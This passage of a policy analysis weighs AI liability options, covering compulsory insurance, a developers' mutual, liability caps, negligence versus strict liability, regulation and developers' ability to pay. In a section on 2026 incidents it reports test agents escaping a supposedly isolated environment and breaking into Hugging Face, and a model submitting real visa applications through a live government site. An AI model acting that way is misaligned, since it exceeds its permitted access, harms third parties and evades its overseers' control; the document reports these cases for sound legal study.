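That record does not settle the matter, because protection against a rare disaster is valuable even if nobody ever uses it. Suppose the chance of the $56.8 billion accident were one in 10,000 each year across all American reactors. The $40.5 billion above the cap would then be a subsidy of about $4 million a year, trivial for such a large industry. If the chance were one in 100, the subsidy would be $405 million a year. The cap is a small subsidy only if severe accidents are very unlikely. Experts disagree much more about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a similar cap for AI developers could be a much larger subsidy.

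### A narrow mandate and a developers' mutual

In his 2025 article, Trout argues that a broad, shallow duty to insure would achieve little. Suppose a law required every AI developer, and many of the businesses that use AI, to hold $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Several insurers would compete to sell it, keeping prices low to win customers and collect data, and they would wait for claims before studying the risk closely. With so many small policies, they would have little reason to examine any one customer. They would also exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and even if it didn't, they would be unlikely to set up a team just for catastrophic risk. An industry insider told Trout that at worst it would become one more task for someone already busy.

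The largest developers could avoid outside scrutiny by using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Google, for example, could pay premiums to its own captive, and the money would stay within the group. No independent insurer would have a reason to question how Google trained its models.

Trout would instead apply the duty to insure only to the few developers at the frontier and to specific catastrophic risks. Each developer would need cover of about $2 billion or more. Its policy could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, biological or nuclear weapons, or harm from the widespread use of AI agents. Captive insurers, which are owned by the companies they insure, would not qualify, and the insurer would need a high rating for financial strength. With so much money at stake on so few customers, the insurer would need to study the risk before any claims came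 in.

He expects ordinary insurers to refuse to provide much more than $500 million of cover, so the government would have to help create a new insurer. He prefers a mutual owned by the developers. It would return any surplus to its members, who would all benefit from research that prevented claims. The members could also lend it engineers who understand frontier models. If the developers could not agree to form a mutual, the government could make insurance companies offer the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

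Trout and colleagues also consider making the other developers pay the remaining damages if an accident bankrupts the one responsible. This would give developers a stronger reason to watch one another.

The comparison with nuclear power is weakest here. Raising $15 billion from 95 reactors costs $158 million per reactor, but raising it from six developers would cost $2.5 billion each. Developers also use similar methods, so several could suffer the same kind of failure at once. Because they compete for the same customers, they would have reason to resist giving a mutual the access it would need to their most valuable secrets, and members could use their control to make entry harder for new companies. Trout relies on the financial-strength rating to guard against members pushing for premiums that are too low, but a strong rating does not prevent them from shutting out rivals.

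### The state as insurer of last resort

Some disasters would be too large for any private insurer to cover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure these risks and charge developers a fee for every large training run. The fee would rise with the estimated danger. Suppose officials valued the harm from a disaster at $1 trillion, and experts put the chance that a run would cause it at 0.01%. The fee would be $100 million, and research that halved the estimated risk would save the developer $50 million.

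Economists call this kind of fee a Pigouvian tax, which charges companies for the harm their activities do to others. The developer pays before any accident, so collecting the fee doesn't depend on whether victims can sue or the company can afford damages. The fee could also apply to the risk of human extinction, where no one would be left to collect an insurance payout.

Estimating the risk is the hard part. Trout proposes regularly surveying experts, including the developers, and paying them by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert would answer the questions and predict how the others would answer, and would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts who expect most others to be honest earn the most by being honest.

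Developers would want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own estimate when setting its fee. But the company could then exaggerate the danger to raise its rivals' fees. To limit this, he relies on independent experts heavily outnumbering developers and on fines for collusion. Even then, honest experts could all be wrong, and nobody can check their estimates against disasters that have never happened.

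The government once charged nuclear operators for its cover according to the maximum power of their reactors. Trout objects that this gave them no reason to run a plant more safely after building it. His own proposal may have a similar flaw. He recommends basing the fee on the amount of computation used in training, and in his sample survey question, experts estimate the danger from any model of a given size. A developer that improved its safeguards would pay less only if the experts lowered their estimate for all such models, which would reduce its rivals' fees just as much. To charge each developer for its own risk, the experts would need to know a lot about its methods.

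Trout would use some of the money to match developers' spending on safety research, giving more to projects that several of them support. Under the formula he recommends, the government would add nothing if one developer gave a project $4 million, but would add $12 million if four developers gave $1 million each. Officials would do little vetting of projects, but they would influence the research by choosing which disasters to ask the experts about and how much harm to assign to each.

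*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation could make the public pay for losses while companies keep the profits. Trout replies that the government already provides this insurance for free, because it could not credibly refuse to help the victims of a major disaster or rescue a critical industry. Charging developers would at least recover some of the cost, but charging them works only if the price reflects the risk. Trout and colleagues describe the federal terrorism insurance programme, created after the 11 September attacks, as a straight subsidy, and say there is evidence that it has created moral hazard.

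### What a cap costs and what it buys

Trout's scheme makes a developer as liable as uncapped strict liability would for accidents that do less damage than the cap. Above the cap, the incentive weakens. The $50 million research programme in the earlier example was worth funding only if the developer expected to pay at least $6.25 billion of the $10 billion in damage, so a $5 billion cap would make it not worth funding.

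A cap especially weakens the incentive to fund research that makes the worst accidents smaller. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would limit the damage from an accident to $20 billion instead of $50 billion. With a cap of $16 billion, the developer would owe $16 billion either way, so liability would give it a reason to prevent the accident but no reason to install the system.

A liability cap weakens deterrence more for developers that could have paid more without it. If an accident caused $50 billion in damage and liability were capped at $16 billion, a start-up with $1 billion would lose its entire $1 billion with or without the cap, but a company with $100 billion would be liable for $16 billion instead of $50 billion.

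Insurance policies already limit what an insurer can lose, which weakens the argument that a liability cap makes the risk insurable. An insurer that sells $2 billion of cover will pay at most $2 billion in damages, even if its customer owes $50 billion. A cap matters most when the law requires the industry to have money ready for everything it might owe, as the Price-Anderson Act does.

Trout's figures do not achieve this. With a $200 billion cap and $2 billion of compulsory insurance, the developer would have to find up to $198 billion itself, much as it would without a cap. With a $2 billion cap, its liability would be fully insured, but a large company would lose most of the deterrent. A cap in between would need other sources of money. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer, government support and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a disaster happens. But these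 bonds are expensive and provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance.

Punitive damages involve the same trade-off. Trout and colleagues say that limiting or banning them could make liability easier to insure, but note that Weil wants to expand them. Weil is also listed as a co-author of their report and supports compulsory insurance, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much deterrence to give up in exchange for insurability.

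Neither side's argument supports limiting liability without securing money for victims in return. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (April 2026) describes an Illinois bill that would restrict lawsuits over disasters, such as those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people. To qualify for protection, a developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was merely careless could meet both conditions. Nuclear operators' liability is also capped, but in exchange they give up most of their legal defences and, with their insurers, cover the first $16 billion of damage.

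## The case for existing fault-based law, and the case for regulation first

Strict liability for AI would need either a new statute or an unusually bold court, and the Trump administration wants neither. Treasury Secretary Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, Eastland reports. President Trump went further, saying the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. Other critics of strict liability doubt that lawsuits of any kind can be the main safeguard, and want the government to set safety rules before anyone gets hurt.

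### The administration's position

On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". The document made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and listed controls and audits that companies should adopt, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Part of its purpose was to prevent "overregulation", according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

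On 9 October the task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", but did not say what the consequences would be. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

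By mid-November the task force had softened its approach. It advised agencies to limit regulatory liability over the next 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website. Officials reportedly worried that the threat of enforcement discouraged companies from sharing information. The advice concerns action by government agencies, so it would not stop a victim from suing.

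### Why existing law might be enough

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that negligence law already applies to AI developers, who owe a duty of care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. Courts also treat a failure to follow industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. A victim could therefore cite the September commitments, or the agencies' voluntary practices, against a developer that ignored them. Voluntary promises could gain legal force this way, and the standard of care would rise as industry practice improved.

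AI companies have publicly warned about misuse of their own models, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that it could not have foreseen a particular harm. Each new incident weakens that defence further. States may still differ on whether developers are liable, as they do on whether gun manufacturers must pay for mass shootings.

Fault-based law also avoids some side effects of strict liability. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development and push AI companies to enter their customers' lines of business. For example, a developer that had to pay for every accident at a bank using its model might prefer to do the bank's work itself.

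Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation, but Weil reports that Frazier also thought it premature to rely on existing tort law, because the norms of AI are still forming. To decide what a reasonable developer would have done, a jury needs some idea of what developers normally do.

### Testing existing law on the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The law firm DWT (2026) describes an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which found that about 700 agents carried out the attack. OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until nearly a week after the breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The agents also breached several other services.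 According to *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), the data they are known to have taken was fairly harmless, consisting of the answers to a test of hacking skill.

Anthropic disclosed a milder case in October. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's live website. The department processed none of them and said its systems had stayed secure.

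Of these organisations, Hugging Face probably has the best claim. Its case would closely resemble an example van der Merwe and colleagues published two years earlier, in which a computer worm escapes from a developer's test environment and damages other people's machines. They thought the developer would plausibly be liable under existing law. Hugging Face could argue that a reasonable company would have contained its agents better and noticed their escape sooner. A jury could assess both arguments without solving any open problem in AI safety, so this is the kind of accident that negligence law handles well. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so it was also clear whom to blame.

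Hugging Face could struggle to recover its losses under either negligence law or the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its main loss was probably the staff time spent investigating the attack and securing its systems, and American courts often refuse to make a careless stranger pay for purely financial losses. The hacking law suits this loss better, because victims can use it to recover the cost of responding to a hack, but they must prove intent. OpenAI meant to run the test, but nothing public suggests that it meant its agents to attack Hugging Face, and the law does not treat an agent as a person with intentions of its own.

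Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the intent requirement was written for human perpetrators. He thought developers could still be held to account under state tort law or by the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair and deceptive business practices. He praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable" but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The commission can help only if it is willing to bring cases, and its chairman attended the November meeting where the task force advised agencies to hold back.

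The sums at stake are also small. The State Department lost almost nothing, and even if Hugging Face recovered every dollar it spent, OpenAI would hardly notice the cost. The same agents might have done far more damage in a hospital's network, but OpenAI would owe nothing for that risk without the punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses.

### Bills that keep the fault requirement

The Hawley-Murphy bill would remove the intent problem by amending the hacking law. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to set up reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both, and Murphy said executives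 might go to prison.

OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that agents in a test of hacking skill could hack, so a case like Hugging Face's would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Without the words "should have known", a developer could protect itself from liability by never testing for dangerous abilities.

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would cover more kinds of harm, including financial losses, and it counts a model's unexpected skills and behaviours as part of its design. Most claims under it require a lack of reasonable care, but a separate clause would make developers strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if they took all possible care. The bill does not define a defective condition, so courts would decide how far this goes beyond negligence. The bill would also help little with accidents during testing, because claimants have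 to show that the product was defective when the developer sold or distributed it, and an agent that escapes from a laboratory may be running on an unreleased model.

Negligence law tends to leave research out of the standard of care. It can also discourage a company from studying its own models, because a record of the dangers it found could help a victim prove that it was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could address this by requiring companies to investigate and document risks, counting such work as evidence of care, or replacing negligence with strict liability for certain risks.

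### When regulation works better than liability

People who put regulation first think liability has deeper problems than the choice between fault and strict liability. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) provides the standard framework for comparing liability with regulation. The comparison depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

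Liability usually has the advantage on knowledge, because companies understand their own activities better than officials do. However, OpenAI took nearly a week to learn what its own agents had done. The victim noticed first, which supports liability, since Shavell counts victims' information about accidents among its strengths. Nobody knows much about the chance of a catastrophe. A government may have information that no single developer has, such as intelligence about foreign hackers or incident reports from all the companies.

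Regulation has an advantage over liability for the largest accidents, where damages can exceed what a company owns. Damages beyond that amount give the company no further reason to be careful, but a safety rule applies before the accident and does not depend on the company's wealth.

Developers' chances of escaping suit depend on the harm. Hugging Face could trace its attacker, but a person may never learn that the criminal who stole their bank password used an AI tool. Harm spread thinly over many people also produces few lawsuits, because each victim loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer. In theory, courts can correct for this by raising the damages. If victims sue successfully after only one accident in four, awards of four times the harm restore the incentive. But a $10 billion accident would then require a $40 billion award, which the company may be unable to pay.

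The running costs of liability and regulation are harder to judge. Courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to inspect companies all the time. But Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more in legal and other expenses for every dollar a victim receives. Supervising a handful of frontier developers should also be cheap compared with supervising millions of drivers, if the government can hire people who understand the models.

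Companies may be unable to pay for the full damage of a catastrophe, which clearly favours regulation over liability. Regulation is also affordable because it would cover only a few companies. Liability still has the advantage in the search for new safeguards, because companies know better than regulators which ones to look for.

### One standard for two developers

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows why the best answer is often to use both. As before, a company spends x on precaution and the chance of an accident is p(x). If an accident would do harm h, the company has assets of y, and victims sue successfully with probability q, then under liability it minimises

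x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. Society would want it to minimise x + p(x)h. Whenever q is below one or y is below h, the company spends too little. A regulator has a different problem. It cannot tell how dangerous each company is, so it has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous.

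Suppose an accident would cause $400 million of harm at developer A and $19.6 billion at developer B. The chance of an accident is 10% if a developer spends $10 million a year on safety, 5% at $20 million and 1% at $100 million, so doubling the spending always halves the risk. Both developers could pay in full, but victims sue successfully after only one accident in four. The table gives yearly figures in millions of dollars, and the last column adds both developers' safety spending to the total expected harm.

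| Approach | A spends | B spends | Total cost to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 20 | 140 | 320 |
| Liability alone | 10 | 70 | 400 |
| Regulation alone, with a standard of 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Both, with a standard of 20 | 20 | 70 | 390 |

Liability alone makes both companies spend half what they should. Regulation alone makes A spend five times what it should, while B still spends too little. With both, the regulator can set a low standard that corrects A's underspending, because the threat of damages already makes B spend well above that standard.

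The gain from combining regulation with liability is small here, and it disappears if liability is weak enough. If victims sued successfully after only one accident in a hundred, for example, the best standard would again be $100 million. The result also changes if the companies pose similar risks, because one standard then suits them all. Frontier developers use similar methods, which strengthens the case for regulating them.

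The model also assumes that the regulator knows what the companies should spend the money on, which is least likely when the money is for research into new safeguards.

### What regulators would require

Bills in Congress show what regulation might involve. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, the bill would require developers to report incidents, preserve records for investigators and be able to shut a model down immediately. It would also let officials order them to slow or stop a system that causes catastrophic harm. A Senate bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to test advanced AI. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests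 AI models for dangerous behaviour, told the Senate hearing that developers should have to evaluate models during development and internal use, and keep a record of the agents' reasoning.

A rule like Hobbhahn's would have covered OpenAI's agents before they attacked anyone. The kill switch would have been less useful, because OpenAI did not know its agents were the attackers. Officials might also choose the wrong rules, or fail to update them as models change. Regulation also faces political obstacles. At the hearing, most Republicans on the panel other than Hawley emphasised competition with China, and the administration remains opposed to new rules.

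Some supporters of regulation also want more liability. Lori Trahan, who drafted the CLAIM Act, has co-sponsored a separate bill on frontier AI and called for federal safety standards.

### Gap-filler or centrepiece

In their 2024 article, van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law should play an important but subsidiary role, filling the gap until proper regulation exists and supporting that regulation afterwards. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation. Besides the limits that Shavell identified, they pointed out that judges sometimes restrict liability for very large harms because they consider it unfair. Cases can take years or even decades to reach judgment, and most settle before a court makes any new law. Like Trout, they worried that the companies most eager to release models might be those that most underestimate the danger. Courts would also need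 expert advice, and many of the leading experts have close professional and social ties to the developers.

They conceded that regulators may fall behind a fast-moving technology and know less than the companies they oversee, and that an industry can lobby a single agency more easily than courts in fifty states. They also accepted that liability, especially strict liability, can lead companies to invest in safety beyond what the rules require.

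Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece because it directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. He contrasted AI with climate change, where officials can measure and tax carbon dioxide emissions but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, he expected it to be hard to measure how much risk a training run adds, but usually easier to trace an accident to the system that caused it.

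Weil argued that regulators have to estimate the same risks as a jury would, but earlier, before a failure has revealed anything about the system. He agreed that judges may develop the law too slowly and wants legislatures to set the rules, since expecting to pay can change a company's behaviour from the day a statute passes. To deal with over-optimistic developers, he proposes compulsory insurance, which he admitted is partly a form of regulation.

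Weil also argued that if a rule is clearly worth its cost, a developer that expects to pay for accidents will probably follow it anyway. But this depends on the developer expecting to pay, and van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that it would for the largest harms.

He conceded in turn that liability would work badly if catastrophes came without smaller accidents first, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents did little to prevent large ones. Because a developer may be unable to keep out hackers working for a foreign government, he would accept some security rules together with direct government help. He also thought that releasing models openly might need direct regulation. Finally, he acknowledged that private lawsuits and most forms of regulation would become much less effective if the government took over the leading laboratories.

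The two sides are therefore closer than their articles' titles suggest, since both want legislatures to improve liability law and accept that some regulation is necessary. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether accidents will come mainly from ignoring known precautions or from not having good enough ones. The Hugging Face attack involved both. Isolation and monitoring are familiar precautions that a rule could have required, but nobody yet knows how to build capable agents that reliably stay within their limits.

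Licensing, an option van der Merwe and colleagues mention, might answer Weil's objection that regulators cannot effectively make companies look for such methods. A developer that had to show a model was safe before releasing it would have a strong reason to fund research that helped it do so. But officials would have to decide what counts as adequate proof, and companies might put their research into passing the official tests instead of reducing the danger.

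### Whether compliance should be a defence

Under strict liability, a developer whose model harms someone would have to pay even if it had followed every rule. In a negligence case, American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence. The AI LEAD Act takes the same approach. A court may consider that a product complied with a safety regulation but can still find it defective, while a product that broke the regulation automatically counts as defective with respect to the risks the regulation covers.

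Developers argue that paying for compliance and then for damages burdens them twice and makes their costs hard to predict. Letting compliance block lawsuits would also reward companies for following rules that inspectors struggle to enforce. But a company with this protection has no financial reason to do more than the rules require. In the two-developer example, B would cut its safety spending from $70 million to the required $20 million. Its chance of an accident would rise from 1.4% to 5%, and its expected annual harm from $280 million to $980 million. To prevent this, the regulator would have to raise the standard to $100 million for both companies, which would remove the benefit of having liability.

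Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that such shields could freeze safety practices while the field is still young. The danger is greatest when a developer can earn protection without making its product safer. In 2025 US Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from lawsuits over errors that an AI product makes when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use it to serve clients. In return, the developer would have to publish an account of how it trained and tested the product, the instructions that govern the product's behaviour, and its known limitations and failures. A patient harmed by a carelessly designed medical tool could still sue the doctor, but could sue the developer only if the developer had been reckless or worse, had broken the disclosure rules or had committed fraud.

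The RISE Act would not have protected OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, because no professional was using the agents to serve a client. The Illinois bill offers a similar exchange of immunity for disclosure in catastrophes, where the effect on safety would matter more. Disclosure improves safety somewhat, since it helps professionals choose better products and researchers find faults. The RISE Act also requires a developer to update its documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new type of failure, or risk losing its immunity for harm that results from the delay. But the 30 days begin only when the developer discovers the failure, so a company that does less research into its product's faults has less to disclose and keeps its immunity.

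## Whether developers could pay for the harm they cause

Liability makes a developer careful only to the extent that the developer expects to pay damages. A company is judgment-proof when victims could not collect enough of its assets to cover the damages it may owe. A start-up that investors value at billions of dollars may still have few assets that victims could seize.

### How limited assets weaken the incentive

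Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the standard analysis. In it, a developer with reachable assets of A, facing an accident that would do harm H, minimises

x + p(x) × min(H, A)

so an accident never costs it more than A. In the earlier example, a $50 million research programme cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.2%, which saved a developer that could pay in full $80 million a year. If the developer has only $4 billion, the programme cuts its expected payments from $40 million to $8 million. That saves $32 million, less than the programme costs, so the developer drops it.

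The public still faces expected harm of $100 million a year. The developer would also keep selling a product that earned only $45 million a year, because it expects to pay $40 million in damages. According to Shavell, companies with few assets take too little care and also engage in too much dangerous activity, which he counts as a separate failure.

Limited assets weaken the developer's incentive less under negligence than under strict liability, provided the court treats the programme as part of reasonable care. A developer that runs the programme is then not liable at all, whereas under strict liability the programme only makes the developer less likely to have to pay. The table shows how much the programme saves the developer each year, in millions of dollars.

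| Reachable assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 8 | 10 |
| $4 billion | 32 | 40 |
| $5.5 billion | 44 | 55 |
| $10 billion | 80 | 100 |

A developer with $5.5 billion would pay for the $50 million research programme under negligence but not under strict liability. This weakens the case for strict liability, but negligence has this advantage only if courts include research in the standard of care, and Weil expects that they won't.

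Having few assets can also make precaution cheaper. The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that a company cannot lose money in a lawsuit if it has already spent it on care. If an accident would take everything the company owns, its victims in effect subsidise its precautions. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this matters less when accidents are rare. With the programme running, an accident would take the developer's $50 million in only one year out of 500, so the subsidy is worth $100,000 a year. If the chance of an accident were 40%, it would be worth $20 million. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money, which reverses Shavell's ranking. The ranking in the table still holds for an accident as rare as this one.

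Insurance can restore the full incentive. Suppose the law requires the developer with $4 billion to hold $10 billion of cover, and the insurer charges exactly the loss it expects. The premium is $100 million a year without the programme and $20 million with it, so the developer saves $80 million and funds the research. The developer would not buy this policy voluntarily, because without insurance it expects to pay only $40 million a year. The other $60 million of the premium would go towards damages it would otherwise escape through bankruptcy. Shavell proves that a company in this position buys no cover if it cares only about its average costs.

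### Evidence from toxic hazards and oil wells

Companies may also arrange to have few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied industries where workers fall ill many years after exposure to a hazard. A large company could hand the dangerous step of production to a small separate firm, which would have little to lose and might no longer exist when the workers sued. Their regressions on the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980 linked the liability rule changes of the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. The evidence is indirect, since it shows where small firms appeared but not why anyone founded them.

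*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a later analysis of state hazardous waste laws, is more encouraging about liability. It compared states over time and found that strict liability made toxic releases less frequent and less severe, once it accounted for the possibility that releases also influence which states adopt the rule. The effect varied with firm size. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

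The best test comes from a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers obtain bonds, which are third-party guarantees to pay if the producer does not. From March 2002, each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when to comply. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) could therefore compare firms that already had bonds with similar firms that did not yet need them.

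The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that about 10% of firms normally left the industry in a year, and that the rule added five or six percentage points. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left in the year the rule took effect, up from about 17% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Production by the smaller four-fifths of firms fell by about 5%. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by firms leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about 3. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23%.

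Price was part of the reason. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports that premiums depended on a driller's ability to pay for environmental damage and on its safety record. Violations of water-protection rules fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst records left the market, so larger and more careful firms took over much of the drilling.

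The Texas drilling case is good evidence that firms take more risks when bankruptcy protects them, and that making them buy coverage can reduce the harm. It is weaker evidence that such a rule encourages safety research. Drilling in Texas became safer partly because different companies did it, and plugging a well requires no invention. A similar rule for AI might push small developers out of the market without leading the remaining ones to look for new safeguards.

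The bonds did not end the problem either. Heritage Standard, a small company that the city of Midland accused of polluting its groundwater, filed for bankruptcy in 2010 and left the state six wells to plug. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that more than 11,000 abandoned wells were on the state's list in January 2026. ProPublica describes a pattern across the American industry in which large companies sell declining wells to ever smaller ones, whose bonds are too small to make plugging worthwhile. A large AI developer could avoid a duty to insure in the same way if it could move its most dangerous work into a thinly funded start-up.

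### Which developers could pay $20 billion

In his 2025 article, Trout asked which AI companies could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, the most he thought insurers could cover for a single company. Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, because each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Small developers such as Mistral, a French start-up, probably could not. Mistral had annualised revenue of about $30 million, and the liability would have been more than three times its valuation of about $6 billion.

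Anthropic and OpenAI were harder to judge. Both were losing money, and Trout thought their survival after a disaster would depend on whether investors would put in more. He thought Anthropic, which had annualised revenue of about $2 billion, would probably be judgment-proof unless it could raise new money.

Trout's figures date from mid-2025, when revenue and losses were both growing fast. OpenAI's revenue had risen from $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024, and the company projected $13 billion for 2025. It reportedly lost $5 billion in 2024, and its own projections implied that it could lose up to $14 billion in 2026. A $20 billion liability would therefore have exceeded its projected revenue for 2025. Either company might still have raised the money if investors believed in the business after the accident.

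That condition matters because neither company was earning a surplus it could pay from. Much of what a start-up owns is also hard to sell. Trout notes that its value lies largely in algorithms, reputation and staff, and that California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If victims took over a disgraced developer, its best researchers might already have left.

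Victims would also have to compete with the developer's other creditors. In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders collect first, and accident victims usually share what remains with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. If a developer had $40 billion left after paying secured lenders, and owed $20 billion to victims and $180 billion for cancelled computing contracts, these creditors would recover 20 cents on the dollar and the victims would get $4 billion. Suppliers could usually claim less than the full price of the contracts, because they could rent the computers to someone else. A developer's revenue or valuation can still greatly overstate what its victims would collect.

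Even Alphabet's wealth may be hard for victims to reach. Shareholders, including a parent company that owns all the shares, do not normally owe a company's debts. If a subsidiary trained and released the model, victims would have to show that the parent was itself responsible or persuade a court to disregard the legal separation between the two companies. Similarly, a court could not ordinarily make Elon Musk use his own fortune to pay damages owed by his company xAI, though Trout thought xAI less likely to be judgment-proof than other start-ups partly because Musk was so rich.

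### Why Trout and Weil disagree about solvency

Trout was surprised to conclude that being judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages owed, was not the industry's main problem, because his earlier papers had treated it as such. He now puts more weight on the race for market share, on safety research that benefits competitors who did not pay for it, and on founders who are too optimistic. His gut feeling is that neither Musk nor OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would behave much differently if he had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

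He also argues that the simple model leaves out what owners lose when a company fails. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, so an accident that bankrupted it would have cost its shareholders far more than the cash in its accounts. Fear of losing future profits can make a company more careful than its current assets would suggest. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric found that a company may take too much care if accidents are the main threat to its survival. But if the main threat is running out of money, it takes less care than the judgment-proof model predicts, because spending on safety makes that more likely. Trout thinks many AI start-ups worry more about falling behind than about a rare disaster, and studies he cites found that financially weak firms tend to have less safe products or more workplace injuries.

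Weil considers inability to pay a central problem because he is thinking of larger accidents. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said a developer whose system killed a million people would go bankrupt and leave most of the damages unpaid. At $10 million a life, a figure American regulators use, the deaths alone would come to $10 trillion, several times Alphabet's market value when Trout ran his test.

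Trout and Weil therefore disagree partly because they are measuring different things. Trout's $20 billion test measures how much difference commercial insurance could make, since insurers could not cover much more, but not whether developers could pay for the harm they might cause. When he ran the test, damages of $200 billion would have been more than three times Anthropic's $60 billion valuation and two-thirds of OpenAI's. Growth could make both companies able to pay for accidents of around $20 billion, but Weil's concern about much larger ones would mostly remain.

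### What could make up the shortfall

Compulsory insurance works well only if the premium depends on what the developer does. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility whose insurer can check that a safety device is in place but not how well the utility trains its operators. Safety research is like the training, because an insurer can confirm that a developer spent $50 million on interpretability but will struggle to tell whether the work cut the risk from 1% to 0.2%.

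If the premium stays the same whatever the developer does, full cover gives the developer less incentive to invest in safety than no cover, because it no longer has anything at stake. Trout reports that Weil would reduce this danger by having the insurance pay only after the developer has used up its own assets. The table shows what the research programme saves a developer with $4 billion in assets under different policies, ignoring the premium's small effect on those assets.

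| Insurance | Premium follows the risk? | Yearly saving ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 32 |
| $10 billion, from the first dollar | Yes | 80 |
| $10 billion, from the first dollar | No | 0 |
| $6 billion, after the developer's own $4 billion | Yes | 80 |
| $6 billion, after the developer's own $4 billion | No | 32 |
| $2 billion, after the developer's own $4 billion | Yes | 48 |

Weil's arrangement is as good as full cover if the insurer prices the risk well, and no worse than having no insurance if it doesn't. The last row uses the $2 billion minimum that Trout proposed for frontier developers. The figure in that row falls just short of the programme's $50 million cost, so a mandate of that size could improve a developer's incentives without persuading it to fund the programme.

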